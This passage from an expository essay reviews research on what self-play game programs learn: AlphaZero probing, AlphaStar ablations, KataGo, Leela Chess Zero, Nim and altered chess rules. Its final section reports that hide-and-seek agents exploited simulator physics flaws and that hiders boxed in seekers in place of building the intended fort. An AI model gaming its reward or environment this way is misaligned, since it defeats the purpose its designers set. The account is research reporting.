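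McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network instead. The team came mostly from DeepMind and Google Brain, and included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They used probing, a method that tests whether a simple formula can recover a human concept from a network's internal activity. When the network processes a position x, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations a(x). The researchers picked a concept and assigned it a number c(x) in each position. One concept was the presence of a passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn able to stop it on its way to the last rank. Another was mobility, a measure of how freely the pieces can move. They then looked for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

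w · a(x) + b ≈ c(x)

over a large set of positions, while keeping most of the weights at zero.

The researchers deliberately used a simple formula. A complicated one could compute the concept directly from the location of the pieces, and its success would then not be evidence about the network. They also fitted the same kind of formula to the network's input, the encoded board. If a concept is easier to predict from the activations than from the board, the network has computed something relevant to it. They repeated this for every block of layers and at many points in training, starting with the random network, to see what AlphaZero learned, when it learned it and where in the network the information appeared.

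Many human concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations than from the board. Many of them emerged at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. McGrath and colleagues then used groups of concepts to predict v, the network's estimate of how the game will end. Early in training, v depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only relatively late. Human beginners also count pieces before they consider anything subtler. However, AlphaZero's choice of openings did not retrace the history of human play.

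The rules of chess may explain the shared ideas. A pawn that reaches the last rank can become a queen, so a player who ignores passed pawns will lose games, whether that player is a person or a program. But AlphaZero's design might also be responsible, if its network and search make some ideas much easier to learn than others. McGrath and colleagues examined a second training run and found it remarkably consistent with the first. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but comparing the runs can't separate the influence of the rules from that of the design, because both runs had the same rules and design.

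The rules of chess seem to explain the basic ideas better than the network's design does. AlphaZero's network design came from Go and suited chess rather poorly, so it is an unlikely source of beliefs about chess. Human players also reached the same ideas with very different brains and training, so the game itself is the most likely cause. The design could still influence finer preferences and the order in which ideas appear, and researchers would have to retrain with another architecture to find out.

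If the rules of chess do force ideas such as the passed pawn on every strong player, those ideas aren't human biases, even though people had them first. Their rediscovery in self-play would then suggest that much of what people believed about chess was correct, and it wouldn't be evidence that human bias survived in the design.

This reasoning covers only the concepts that the team tested, and people chose those concepts. Many came from conventional chess engines, whose programmers had written human ideas into the code that scores positions. Probes of this kind can find only ideas that people already had, so the results would have been the same if AlphaZero had also developed many ideas of its own. The concepts recovered from AlphaZero also tended to match the human versions only partly. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing measures correlation. A concept may be recoverable from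 the activations without affecting which move AlphaZero chooses.

### Ideas that strong players did not have

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) therefore searched AlphaZero's network for concepts without naming any in advance. The study used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then looked for patterns in how the network represented them. It kept only patterns that were both informative and new. To check that a pattern was informative, the study taught it to another AI agent. To check that it was new, the study compared AlphaZero's games with human games using spectral analysis, which breaks a large table of numbers down into its main underlying patterns. AlphaZero's games contained features that were absent from the human ones.

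These concepts have no names, so the researchers illustrated each one with a set of chess positions. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the examples, and all four got better at solving similar positions. With only four players, some of the gain could be due to practice. But grandmasters have already practised chess positions for many years, so an improvement after a short course of examples is notable.

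If grandmasters can learn these ideas, limits on human understanding don't explain why human chess lacked them. A more likely reason is that players learn from teachers, books and each other, and had not explored in that direction. Human examples would pass this kind of gap on to a program, and self-play can avoid it.

Some of the difference comes from differing objectives rather than habit. AlphaZero learns to evaluate a position assuming that both sides will play as well as possible. A grandmaster plays against people and may sensibly prefer a slightly weaker move that is harder for the opponent to answer. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* lists this difference among its findings. Its description of AlphaZero as trained "without prior knowledge or human bias" is too strong, because the study examined what AlphaZero had learned and did not test different designs.

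*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It estimated the quality of each decision by using a superhuman Go program to compare win rates across 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for each human move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions.

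Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break away from traditional strategies. If so, some of those traditions were habits that the game did not require, and a program trained on games from before 2016 would have learned them. The study is observational, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed. Its measure of quality is also biased towards the programs, because a professional who copies a program's usual moves will score well with a similar program even where both programs are wrong, and self-play programs do misjudge some kinds of Go position. Some of the apparent break from tradition may therefore be imitation of the programs.

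### StarCraft II without human replays

In the video game StarCraft II, leaving out human examples had the opposite effect. Each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, raises an army, and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Both sides act at the same time and see only part of what the other is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

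DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league, Grandmaster, in 2019 and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a system that relied on 971,000 replays, which are complete records of human games, by players in the top 22 per cent. It used them in three ways:

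- *As a starting point.* AlphaStar first learned to imitate the players in the replays, and self-play began from the resulting policy.
- *As an anchor.* During self-play, the program incurred a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy.
- *As a source of strategies.* In some games, it received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a replay, such as the order in which a player had made the first 20 buildings and units.

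To measure what the replays contributed, the researchers trained versions of AlphaStar that used them to different degrees, and rated each version on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human replays | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no self-play | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
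| The same, with strategies from replays as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was barely better than a bot that does nothing. The game's weakest built-in opponent scored 418, and its "Elite" opponent, which DeepMind (2019) placed at about the gold level for a human player, well below Grandmaster, scored 603. Adding self-play after imitation raised the program's score by only 84 points over imitation alone. When the researchers also penalised it for departing from human play, its score rose by another 380 points. Unlike a Go program that did better once it was free to abandon human habits, AlphaStar needed the penalty to keep it from abandoning them too soon.

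Vinyals and colleagues explain this as a problem of exploration. Suppose the program has learned to fight well with ground units. If it then builds aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose, so it learns by trial and error to avoid them. It would discover that aircraft are useful only if it happened to carry out a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Human replays show it that the strategy exists and roughly how to use it.

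AlphaStar also lacked the tree search that supplies AlphaZero's training targets. In StarCraft II, the opponent's hidden forces and the number of possible actions make looking ahead very difficult. Random play is enough to get AlphaZero started, but in StarCraft II it would probably rarely destroy a base, so the learner would have almost no reward to learn from.

The ablation shows that AlphaStar's design depended heavily on the replays, and Vinyals and colleagues call their use of human data critical. It doesn't prove that self-play can't succeed at StarCraft II without replays, because the researchers used one map, one match-up between the game's three races and a limited amount of training. They had also selected and tuned the parts of the architecture by how well each performed at imitating human players, which put the version without human data at a disadvantage from the start.

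The replays also affected how the finished program played. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can, and could target places outside its camera view more accurately, but it did not seem to exploit these abilities. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to what it had learned from people, who can't play that way. This is a clear case of human bias, because the rules AlphaStar played under allowed the actions it didn't use. Some of what it learned from the replays was not bias, however, because it had to beat human opponents online, and knowing which strategies they tend to use is part of that task.

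OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for another complex video game, Dota 2, learned through self-play without replays of human games. It beat a professional team and won 99.4 per cent of its games against online players. But its designers wrote rewards by hand to guide it, simplified some of the rules, allowed only a subset of the game's characters, and programmed certain parts of the play directly. The argument that self-play moves human bias elsewhere fits this case much better than it fits Go, since the designers supplied some of the guidance that AlphaStar got from human games.

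## What the network architecture decides

Experiments without human games show what those games contributed, but researchers have to change the network and keep the training method the same to find out what the architecture contributes.

A different architecture can change how fast a program learns, how strong it eventually becomes, or what it learns. Human bias would show up in what the program learns. A large effect on strength doesn't prove that the designers' beliefs got into the program, because some networks are better at fitting patterns of every kind.

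### Why convolution suits Go

Each filter in a convolutional layer typically covers a patch of 3 × 3 points. It multiplies the numbers at those points by its weights and adds up the results. The filter repeats this at every point on the board, producing a new grid of numbers for the next layer.

Using the same weights at every point on the board greatly reduces the number of weights in the network. AlphaZero's network had 256 filters in each layer, so a layer needed 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000. If each of the 361 points had its own weights, the layer would need about 213 million. Sharing weights does little harm in Go because the rules are the same all over the board.

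Silver and colleagues also count Go's symmetry as a reason the game suits the network, although convolution alone does not exploit it. A filter that detects a shape won't detect its mirror image, so AlphaGo Zero's designers fed it rotated and reflected positions. Silver and colleagues add that Go is convenient because a move is just a point on the board and every game ends in a win or a loss.

Distance is probably the most serious of the reasons given for expecting a worse fit in chess. With 3 × 3 filters, information travels one square per layer. A bishop on a1 can capture a piece on h8 in a single move, but the network needs seven layers to connect those squares. AlphaZero's network had about 40 layers, which was enough to connect them, but each layer in between had to pass the information along in addition to its other computations.

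Go has long-distance tactics too. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group and the other escapes one step at a time, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. The outcome can depend on one stone in the opposite corner. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports, as a surprise, that AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only much later in training, although they are among the first things human players learn. The delay is therefore hardly a human bias. A network built from local filters would plausibly have this difficulty, but a ladder also takes many moves to play out, so the search may contribute just as much. The researchers didn't retrain with a different network to find out.

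### Four networks trained on the same games

DeepMind's researchers measured the effect of architecture on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 600 points gives 0.97.

AlphaGo Zero used a single network in place of AlphaGo's two. The network was also residual, meaning that each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. This makes deep networks easier to train, because a block can pass its input through unchanged when changing it wouldn't help.

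The researchers built all four combinations of separate or combined policy and value networks with a plain or residual design. They trained each on the same collection of games AlphaGo Zero had played against itself after 72 hours of training, then had each play using AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that the residual design added over 600 Elo points and that combining the networks added around another 600.

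Combining the two networks helped partly because a single network runs faster, which leaves more time for search. The researchers thought it mattered more that a network trained on both tasks has to develop internal features that serve both. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win.

A lead of 1,200 points means losing about one game in a thousand. The self-play network finished only about 500 points ahead of the human-trained network with the same architecture. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it supports one of the critics' claims, that the design can affect strength at least as much as the human games do.

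DeepMind's researchers took the residual network from image recognition, where it had been the leading method for classifying pictures, and chose their training settings to match. They didn't base the design on anyone's opinion about good Go moves, so this choice doesn't support the claim that the design carries human beliefs about the game.

The comparison is also not a full substitution test, because all four networks learned from a strong program's games instead of producing their own training data. In self-play, a weaker network plays weaker games and then learns from them, which could widen the gap, but longer training might narrow it.

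### KataGo and the value of Go-specific design

KataGo, an open-source Go program, allows a better test because its developer retrained it by self-play with individual components removed. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) set out to reduce the computation that AlphaZero's method needs. KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. After 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had used about 50 times as much computation.

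Wu then ran ablations, experiments that each remove one component and measure what is lost. Each run lasted about two days. The last column shows how much each component speeds up training.

| Component removed | Elo rating after about two days | Speed-up from the component |
|---|---|---|
| None (full version) | 1,329 | |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
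| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1,168 | 1.55 times |
| Varying the length of the search | 1,242 | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 times |
| Forcing trials of unlikely moves | 1,276 | 1.25 times |

Global pooling makes up for the short reach of convolution. At a few places in the network, KataGo calculates the average and maximum of certain features over the whole board and passes the results back to every point, so what happens in one corner can affect the evaluation of another. Go often requires this, as in a ko, where a player may not retake a stone at once and so first makes a threat elsewhere. Wu adds that strong players choose simple moves when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing, so even a local decision depends on the whole board. Removing global pooling made little difference early in training but more later. Wu suspected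 that its value would have kept growing after the two days, in which case it may raise KataGo's final strength as well as its speed of learning.

The ownership and score targets address a different problem, which is that AlphaZero trains its estimate of who will win on one result per game. If the program loses because it misjudged the top left corner, the result doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo also has to predict who will own each point at the end and the winning margin, so the error shows up at the points it misjudged. People designed these targets, but the rules of Go determine their values, since the score is a count of the points each side owns, plus a fixed compensation for the player who moves second.

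The Go-specific inputs are the closest thing in KataGo to human Go knowledge. They mark groups with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent plays there. Wu also adjusted how the program passes near the end of a game. Ordinary code can calculate all the inputs from the rules, so they can't be wrong in the way a preference for a bad opening can. But a human still chose which facts to give the network, and that choice might tilt the program's style, perhaps towards fights that depend on ladders. The ablation measured strength, so it would not have detected such a tilt.

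The product of the six factors is about 9.1. The two that are specific to Go, the ownership and score targets and the inputs with the passing rules, account for a factor of 2.6, and the four general ones for 3.6. Wu concludes that AlphaZero succeeded without game-specific inputs but is "far from obsoleting them". This seems right about efficiency, but the runs were too short to show whether a version without the Go-specific parts would eventually catch up, and Wu lacked the computing power to run them for longer.

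DeepMind trained AlphaZero to the end with two representations of chess moves, and the resulting programs were about equally good. One representation used grids that line up with the board, so the network can learn a knight's jump once and apply it from any square. The other used a flat list of moves, which loses that advantage and would explain why training was slightly slower. Silver and colleagues add that training "worked robustly for many reasonable choices" of representation, although they had to judge what counted as reasonable.

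So some choices greatly affect how fast a network learns but hardly affect how strong it becomes. Strength is a poor guide to what a network has learned, however. Nobody can check a network's evaluation of an ordinary chess or Go position against the true value, though anyone can do this in some simpler games.

### Nim, where a network can be checked against the truth

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete theory of the game in 1901.

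The theory relies on the nim-sum. To find it, write each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. An odd count gives 1 and an even count gives 0. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

The nim-sum is binary 010, or 2. A player who faces a nonzero nim-sum can win by making it zero. Here the only way to do that is to take two counters from the heap of 3. That leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and every binary column then has an even number of ones.

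This works because a move changes only one heap and therefore at least one binary digit. If every column is even, any move makes some column odd. If some column is odd, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column, and the player can reduce that heap to make all the columns even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who always leaves a nim-sum of zero will eventually take the last counter.

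Each column of the nim-sum is a parity, which depends only on whether the column contains an odd or even number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the result, so partial information can be worthless. Suppose the third heap is covered and is equally likely to hold any number of counters from 0 to 7. If the visible heaps hold 3 and 4, their nim-sum is 7, so the player to move is losing only if the covered heap holds exactly 7. Any two visible heaps of up to 7 counters likewise leave one losing possibility and seven winning ones, so seeing them doesn't improve a guess about who is winning.

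In chess, someone who can see only three quarters of the board and finds that White has an extra queen there can reasonably bet on White. A network can therefore learn about material first, as AlphaZero did, and refine its judgement later. In Nim, a rule that uses all but one of the heaps may predict the winner no better than a constant guess. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and in Nim the early steps barely improve its predictions.

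In *Impartial Games* (2022, since revised), Zhou and Riis tested self-play on this problem. They wrote an AlphaZero-style program for Nim, with tree search and a network that predicts both moves and winners. The network was a long short-term memory network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. In principle this suits parity, since the memory only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even. The five-heap board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added another of 13. The search used 50 simulations per move on five heaps, 60 on six and 100 on seven.

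The network became much worse at telling winning positions from losing ones as the board grew. On five heaps, it was right 90 per cent of the time after 500 rounds of training. On six heaps its accuracy was a little over 60 per cent. On seven it stayed near 50 per cent, and the network's moves were almost indistinguishable from random ones. The five-heap board has 3,840 possible positions and the seven-heap board has 645,120, still far fewer than Go.

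Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which wins from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position. On five heaps, the program opened like a champion, giving a probability of 97.9 per cent to the correct first move, which takes the whole heap of 9. It was not an expert, because it missed the winning move in a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. There, the two fives cancel out and the nim-sum of 1 and 3 is 2, so the only winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2. The network gave 97.4 per cent to reducing it to 1, and the search still had not corrected this after four million simulations. The reported percentages imply that the search tried the right move only once in the first 65,536 simulations. The game has only 3,840 positions, so a program that worked through all of them would have found the move at once.

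They estimate that the method can handle fewer than ten heaps, though they would have expected a capable learner to handle more than fifty. Their reported runs stop at seven, so the exact limit is less certain than the trend.

### Is the failure human bias?

Poor exploration or unstable training could also produce these results, so Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap board. In one, they kept everything else the same but replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate entry for every position. A table can't generalise from one position to another, so it lacks a network's bias towards some generalisations over others. The tables chose moves with about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly double the network's, but predicted the winner no better than the network did. The same self-play procedure could therefore find good moves that the network failed to learn.

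In the other experiment, the network stayed the same but the game changed. Each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those, which removed parity from the problem. The best plan is then to take one counter at a time and outlast the opponent. The program learned this within ten rounds of training.

The lookup tables are better evidence than the altered game. The altered game removes parity from Nim, but it also makes "take one counter" the right kind of move in every position, which almost any learner would pick up quickly. However, the tables were tried only on five heaps, where the network had done comparatively well. On seven heaps, where the network did no better than guessing, a table might also fail, because it would have to visit a large share of the 645,120 positions.

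Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they tried only one kind of network, and they don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. Their network reads the heaps in a fixed order, although the order makes no difference to the game, so a network that ignored order might do better. They also trained on a small scale, with eight ordinary processors generating the searches. Earlier theoretical work they cite suggests parity on long inputs is hard for transformers too.

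People chose the network, and their choice affected what the program learned, which is more than most of the Go experiments can establish. But the failure is hard to trace to a human belief. Nobody who builds such a program thinks the number of odd columns is irrelevant to Nim, and the designers picked their network partly because it could in theory represent parity. The way people train neural networks favors rules that can be learned bit by bit. No one intended this inductive bias, and the resulting errors are the program's own.

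The program plays Nim badly because it lacks something that people know. A designer who knew Bouton's theory could give the network the nim-sum as an extra input, much as Wu gave KataGo information about ladders, and the game would become easy. More human input would fix the problem here, although both sides of the dispute tend to assume that human influence distorts what a program learns.

The same weakness occurs in chess, where search usually hides it. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a position with a few pawns arranged to work like a small game of Nim. Its network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 per cent and the winning one 20.7 per cent. The search corrected the mistake after evaluating three positions.

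### Chess engines in 2026

The network in that test was convolutional. Leela's convolutional networks were weak at ideas that connect distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind each other to attack the same target. One would expect this weakness in a network that passes information one square at a time, and a great deal of self-play had not removed it.

Leela Chess Zero moved to transformers in 2022, according to its Chessprogramming wiki page. In a transformer, every part of the input can draw directly on every other part. Leela's treats each of the 64 squares as a unit, as a language model treats a word or part of a word, so a single layer can connect opposite corners of the board, such as a1 and h8.

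Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) compares the networks without search, so each plays the move it rates highest. The transformer BT4 was 270 Elo points stronger than T78, the project's best convolutional network, a difference at which the stronger player scores about 83 per cent. BT4 also had fewer parameters and used less computation. The developers had added components to help the transformer use its connections well in chess, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of these components from the effect of switching to a transformer.

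Training still matters when the architecture stays the same. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes chess puzzle tests of two networks with the same architecture, T2 and T80. Reinforcement learning had considerably improved T80's choice of moves on the hardest puzzles.

Leela's transformers show that convolution isn't necessary in chess. This doesn't refute Marcus, who had doubted that DeepMind could do as well, as quickly, without convolution or a substitute for it. A transformer also applies the same weights to every square, and Leela's developers had years of experience to build on. The switch to transformers removed only convolution's preference for nearby squares, which was never a human belief about chess, since DeepMind's own researchers had warned that it suited the game badly.

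These networks also learn things that their designers didn't build in. AlphaZero looks ahead through its tree search, which people wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* found that Leela's transformer represents good future moves internally before any search begins, and that in certain positions its output depends heavily on them. The network had apparently learned a limited form of look-ahead. The study examined a trained transformer, so it can't show whether a convolutional network would have learned the same thing.

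Unlike Leela, its main rival, Stockfish began with a hand-written evaluation and added a neural network later. The 2016 version scored a position by adding up hand-written features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. Version 12 added a small, fast neural network of a type first used in shogi. According to the Stockfish project, the network calculates its score from basic inputs and was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish still looked ahead with alpha-beta search, a hand-designed method that discards any line of play it can prove is no better than one already found.

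Stockfish's developers have since gone back to choosing some of the network's inputs by hand. Version 18, released in 2026, added "Threat Inputs", which *Stockfish TI is coming* describes as a selection of pairs of pieces and the squares they stand on. The developers report a gain of up to 46 Elo points for the whole release. Version 19, also from 2026, removed the threat inputs that had proved redundant, and the developers report a further gain of up to 44 points. These inputs follow from the rules, like KataGo's liberties and ladders, but people decide which to include.

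Leela has come closer to Stockfish but has not caught up. In the final of season 23 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, it lost 19 pairs of games to Stockfish and won 2, while in seasons 24 and 25 it lost 9 and won 5. Stockfish's developers say that their engine still consistently wins engine championships. Hardware complicates any comparison between the two designs, but these results count somewhat against the view that removing human input always produces the strongest player.

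Stockfish's search also contains clear examples of human beliefs about chess. The 2016 version used null-move pruning, which lets a player pass during the search, though the rules forbid it, and abandons the line if the position is still good enough after the pass. Silver and colleagues explain that this technique assumes making a move is better than passing. The rules don't require that to be true, and it is false in zugzwang, where every available move makes the player's position worse. The programmers kept the technique because it saved the engine so much work, and they added rough tests to avoid using it in zugzwang. AlphaZero's search doesn't make this assumption.

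## What the rules and rewards of the simulated environment decide

Null-move pruning assumes that moving is better than passing, which can be wrong because the rules of chess determine whether it is true. The rules themselves can't be wrong about chess, because they define it. A bishop moves diagonally because players agreed that it does, and a program that learns the exact consequences of such rules has learned the game. A driving simulator also has rules, such as how quickly a car stops on a wet road or what other drivers do when someone cuts in front of them. These rules are people's hypotheses about real roads and drivers, so they may be false.

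The claim that self-play moves human bias into the environment is therefore much more plausible for driving than for chess. Let J_sim(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns in the simulator, and J_real(π) what it would earn in the situation the designers care about. For chess, the two are equal. For driving, suppose they differ by at most ε for every possible policy. If πₛ is the best policy in the simulator and π* is the best in reality, then

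J_real(π*) ≤ J_sim(π*) + ε ≤ J_sim(πₛ) + ε ≤ J_real(πₛ) + 2ε.

The outer steps follow from the limit on the simulator's error, and the middle step holds because no policy beats πₛ in the simulator. The return of πₛ in reality is therefore at most 2ε below that of the best policy.

This condition has to hold for every policy, including strange ones that nobody would think of trying. A simulator could be very accurate about ordinary driving and badly wrong about a car that scrapes along a crash barrier to take a corner faster. Training searches for policies with a high simulated reward, and some have one only because the simulator is wrong about them.

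### Chess with one rule changed

If the rules define the task, changing them should change what a self-play program learns, even when its design stays the same. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), by Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, mostly from DeepMind and again including Vladimir Kramnik, tested this by retraining AlphaZero from random parameters under nine altered versions of chess. The network, search and training settings were the same each time. Two versions restricted castling, the move that brings the king to safety beside a rook. Five changed how pawns move, one let players capture their own pieces, and one made stalemate, where a player has no legal move but is not in check, a win for the opponent instead of a draw.

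Each trained program then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. The table shows the draw counts from *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* alongside the paper's estimates of each piece's value in pawns.

| Rules | Draws at one second | Draws at one minute | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
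| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also move back | 91.6% | 99.0% | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| "Torpedo": pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |

The piece values come from a formula that predicts the result of a game, z, from nothing but the difference between the two sides' piece counts:

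z ≈ tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅)

Here d₁ is one side's lead in pawns, d₂ its lead in knights, and so on through bishops, rooks and queens. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. Tomašev and colleagues chose the weights that best fitted the fast games, then divided each weight by the pawn's.

For classical chess, the resulting piece values are close to those beginners learn, which are 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. When pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth only 1.8 pawns, and AlphaZero often gives up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which would be a bad trade in classical chess. The other pieces keep roughly the same value relative to each other. A queen is worth 3.1 knights in classical chess and 3.3 with sideways pawns. The main change is that pawns are stronger, as one would expect given their extra moves.

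McGrath and colleagues left open whether the familiar human ideas in AlphaZero's network came from the rules or from the design. Tomašev and colleagues kept the same design and changed the rules, and the piece values changed too. If the network or the search had a built-in preference for the traditional values, that preference should have carried over to the altered games. The design could still affect finer points of play, but it doesn't seem to be the source of the piece values taught to beginners.

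Removing castling also changed the openings. In classical chess, AlphaZero strongly prefers to answer 1. e4 with the Berlin Defence, and White's main reply to that is to castle. Without castling, that line can't be played, and the network's preferences after 1. e4 spread over many more continuations. Kramnik relied on the Berlin Defence in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov, when chess engines rated the resulting endgame as worse for Black by about a pawn. Engines now rate most of these positions as equal, so AlphaZero's preference matches a human judgement that was once at odds with the evaluations of conventional programs. That judgement depends on the right to castle, which took its current form only in the 17th century.

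The draw rates need more caution because longer thinking time produced more draws in every version. Much of the difference between the versions may therefore reflect how hard they are to play well rather than how they would end under perfect play. The researchers had no strong opponents to test the programs against in the new games, so they couldn't measure how good each program was. They relied partly on Kramnik's judgement and acknowledged that some versions might have benefited from different training settings. Torpedo chess produced so many more decisive games that chance can't explain the gap. Counting stalemate as a win had a much smaller effect. According to *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later journal article on the same experiments, it led to 2.4 per cent fewer draws at one second per move and only 0.8 per cent fewer at one minute.

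The rules of chess reflect human taste, since people adjusted them over centuries to make the game more enjoyable. In shatranj, an ancestor of modern chess, stalemate was a win. The values AlphaZero assigns to positions and the openings it prefers depend on that history. But a program built to play modern chess has to play by the modern rules, so learning them isn't a bias. Presenting what AlphaZero learned as a general truth about strategy would be a bias. A preference for the Berlin Defence, for example, is correct, as far as anyone knows, for the one set of rules that people happened to settle on.

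### Conventions that the rule book leaves out

AlphaZero's training game differs slightly from official chess. Silver and colleagues report that games exceeding a maximum length were scored as draws, a rule that is not part of the task itself. A player who is slowly losing can therefore draw by surviving until the limit, which could teach the program to undervalue very long wins. The effect is probably small in chess because the official rules have a similar limit, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

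AlphaZero's training also has no discounting (the discount factor γ is 1), so a win is worth the same however many moves it takes. If γ were 0.99 per move, a win ten moves away would be worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a win fifty moves away about 0.61, so training would favour the faster win. Tomašev and colleagues found signs of the missing discount in the program's play. In the chess variant where players can capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen for no purpose when it was already winning. In the variant where stalemate counts as a win, 37 per cent of decisive fast games ended in stalemate, partly because the program often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate.

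A human player would find these games odd. The designers' choice led the program to play this way, but the play doesn't reflect a human habit, because people generally prefer to finish a won game. The program scores fast and slow wins equally, which is also correct under the rules, since they give no credit for speed.

The value assigned to a draw can change which move is best. AlphaZero counts a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, which matches the usual tournament scoring of 1, ½ and 0. Some tournaments instead give three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, which would put a draw at −1/3 on AlphaZero's scale. Suppose a player can either accept a certain draw or try a risky attack that wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. The attack has an average value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than a draw under the usual scoring but better than a draw under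 the three-point system. Neither system is more correct for chess in general, but a program that trained under one and competed under the other would take too many or too few risks.

### Hide-and-seek and the flaws in its physics

Programmers can check a chess environment against the rule book, but for many simulated worlds the code is the only complete statement of the rules, and the programmers may not know everything it permits. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI built in a physics simulator. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. They can push objects, grab them and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

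The reward depends mainly on who can see whom. At each step, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of the game, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything, so the hiders have time to prepare. An agent that goes too far outside the play area incurs a penalty of 10. There is no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Even so, six stages of strategy appeared as the agents trained against copies of themselves:

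1. *Running and chasing.* The hiders ran away and the seekers pursued them.
2. *Building shelters.* After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together and lock them to form a shelter.
3. *Using ramps.* Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. *Removing ramps.* Within a further 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building.
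5. *Box surfing.* After about 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter.
6. *Locking everything.* The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box surfing works because the simulator lets agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they are touching the ground, so an agent that grabs the box it is standing on can move itself and the box together. Nobody added that rule to make surfing possible. Baker and colleagues list it among the small inaccuracies the agents exploited, along with flaws in the simulated physics and the hiders' trick of leaving the arena while shielding themselves with boxes.

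In a variant of the game, the researchers rewarded the hiders for protecting food from the seekers, to encourage them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in, which worked better.

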